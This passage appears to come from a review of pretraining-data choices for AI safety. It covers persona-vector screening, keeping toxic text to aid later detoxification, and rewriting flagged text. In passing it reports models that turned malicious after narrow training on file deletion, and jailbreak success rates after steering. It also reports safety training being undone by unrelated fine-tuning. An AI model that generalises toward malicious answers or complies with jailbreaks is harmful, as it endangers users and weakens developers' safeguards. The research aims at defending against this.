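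Comparing models can still reveal the cause. Nief and colleagues cite Schrodi and colleagues (2025), who traced the transfer of a preference from teacher to student to a few "divergent tokens", where the two models would have chosen different numbers. When they left those tokens out of training, the preference didn't transfer.

### Selecting by the model's activations

Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) also use a model to judge the data, but don't need access to a teacher. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a developer only has to describe a trait in words, such as "evil" or "sycophantic". An automated procedure then prompts the model to show the trait and to suppress it, and records the activations (the numbers inside the network) each time. The persona vector $v$ is the average activation when the model is prompted to show the trait minus the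 average when it is prompted to suppress it.

To screen a training sample with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the developer compares the answer with the one the model would have given by itself, $y'$:

$$\Delta(x,y) = \frac{\bigl(h(x,y) - h(x,y')\bigr)\cdot v}{\|v\|},$$

where $h$ is the average activation over the answer. A high value means that training on the sample would probably push the model towards the trait. Comparing the two answers matters because a question about war crimes might produce activations in the "evil" direction whatever the answer.

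Such a screen is useful when the text itself looks harmless. The textbook *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a model that learned a narrow task, deleting files by force, and then gave malicious answers to general questions. A harm classifier could easily mistake the deletion commands for ordinary system administration. The textbook also reports that persona vectors predicted the personality changes that such narrow training causes, and that the screen catches samples that LLM-based content filters miss. The second finding is the best evidence so far for selecting by activations, but it doesn't show that the screen has better overall precision or recall than an LLM judge.

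The developer also has to think of a trait before screening for it. A screen for "evil" might well pass a sample that makes the model lazy. For some traits, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) could not find a direction with the standard procedure, but recovered one from a related fine-tuned model.

Screening a corpus before pretraining is even harder, because there is no model yet to produce the activations. But *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found persona vectors within the first 0.22% of the training of OLMo-3, an open model, and these early vectors could still steer the finished chatbot. In principle, a developer could take a vector from an early checkpoint and use it to screen the remaining text. However, just running the model on all that text would take about a third as much compute as training on it, and the study does not establish which data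 create the vectors.

### The case for keeping toxic text

Even text that causes bad behaviour may be worth keeping, because it can teach a model to recognise that behaviour. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on versions of C4 with different amounts of toxic text removed. The most heavily filtered versions produced the models that were least toxic but worst at identifying toxic language. On every identification test, the best model came from an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

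Filtering also affected unrelated tasks. Removing the most toxic 24% of the corpus lowered the average score on question answering by 2.0%, and removing 39% lowered it by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues note that this could come from having less data alone. However, their filter for low-quality text removed 27% of C4 and raised the average by 1.2%, so the choice of text must matter too. Toxicity filtering may have lowered scores because books, which contain some of the best writing in a corpus, also scored as the most toxic source.

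These models are small and old, and few people now use a language model straight after pretraining. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, therefore asked what happens after a developer has also tried to make the model less toxic. They trained versions of OLMo-1B on the same amount of text from C4, plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up 0% to 25% of the total. They then used Perspective API to score the models' responses to prompts from Toxigen, which concerns minorities, and from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which had found that models could still produce toxic text after further training on cleaner data.

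| Treatment after pretraining | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Polite instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

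Lower scores mean less toxicity. DPO is a form of preference training, and steering shifts the model's activations away from a "toxic" direction as it generates text. The model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the model trained without it when neither was treated, but it was less toxic with any of the treatments.

Li, Chen and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than it has separate directions, so some have to overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, they define its entanglement as

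$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

An entanglement value near 1 means that steering one concept also shifts another. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare concept fell as its share of the training data grew. Toxicity may work the same way in a language model. Simple classifiers that read OLMo's activations were about 0.9 percentage points better at recognising toxic text when 4chan made up 25% of the training data. The average gain was small, but more parts of the network became especially good at recognising toxic text, and steering uses only the best 30.

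The advantage shrinks if we account for how much steering harms ordinary prediction. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model raised the prediction loss to about the same level (2.88 and 2.85). At that level, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Li, Chen and colleagues also report that jailbreaks succeeded on 38.5% of prompts for the steered 4chan model and 46% for the steered clean one, but with 200 prompts that difference could be due to chance.

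Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data and rose again beyond that, though the researchers expect the best share to vary between models. Releasing the weights of such a model is also risky, because anyone who runs it without the steering gets the more toxic version.

This is an argument against filtering toxic text before training, but not against unlearning it later. NPO is adapted from DPO, which worked far better on the model trained on 4chan. A developer could therefore leave toxic text in the corpus, then use the same toxicity classifier to choose examples for a forget set.

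### Rewriting instead of removing

Maini, Goyal and colleagues object that treatment after pretraining only hides what a model has learned. In their tests, ordinary safety training brought the success rate of harmful requests close to zero. A little more fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, unrelated to safety, then nearly quadrupled the rate for a model with standard pretraining.

But their answer isn't to delete everything a classifier flags. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), then trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of it. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after the fine-tuning on mathematics:

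| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| + rewritten versions of text with scores 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| + refusals based on text with scores 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| + moral lessons based on the same text | 20.0% |
| + warning tags in harmful text | about 8% |

Removing the flagged text made the model slightly less safe. The five-point rise may be partly chance, but it is not evidence that removal alone helped. Maini, Goyal and colleagues think the model had seen too little unsafe text to learn how to respond to it. Li, Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about toxicity.

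The rewritten versions keep the facts and change the setting. For example, an image gallery page showing a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The warning tag is a special token inserted at random places in harmful passages. When the model writes an answer, it drops the half of its candidate continuations that seem most likely to lead to the tag. Using the tags only in fine-tuning worked much less well, and about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training.

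All this depends on a classifier, and theirs makes many mistakes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used the published classifier on another corpus and checked 975 documents that it had scored as severe. Only 2.7% were severe and 61% were benign, including safety data sheets, source code and website ownership records. The "score 0" version therefore probably left out some harmless text, although average scores on general tests hardly changed (42.7% against 42.8% with unfiltered data). Rewriting a wrongly flagged document does less damage than deleting it, because a rewritten safety data sheet can still list which chemicals not to mix. Turning the same sheet into a refusal could teach the model to withhold safety advice.

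### Why knowledge is different

Removal works much better when the target is knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filters brought performance on hazardous biology close to chance, and Rathi and Radford's largest models answered everyday medical questions correctly about a tenth as often after token filtering. The missing facts were hard to infer from the remaining text. Insults are easier to reconstruct because they need only ordinary words and some idea of what people find hurtful.

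Rathi and Radford also found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. The research on toxicity might suggest the opposite, that a model must know a subject to refuse questions about it. A model can recognise a medical question and refuse it without knowing the answer, whereas avoiding toxic language is harder to separate from knowing what it looks like.

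The evidence from Longpre and from Li, Chen and their colleagues applies to toxic language and doesn't justify keeping instructions for weapons in a corpus. Maini, Goyal and colleagues mainly tested harmful compliance, where the model needs to learn how to respond as well as what to leave out. The argument for keeping flagged text is weakest for personal data, because a model can learn what a phone number looks like from invented ones.

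Some developers already combine removal with training on how to respond. Reflection AI says it removed sexually explicit and similar material from Beam's corpus, scrubbed sensitive personal data, and deleted near-duplicates to reduce memorisation. It then trained a separate model on safety and merged that model's behaviour into the final one.
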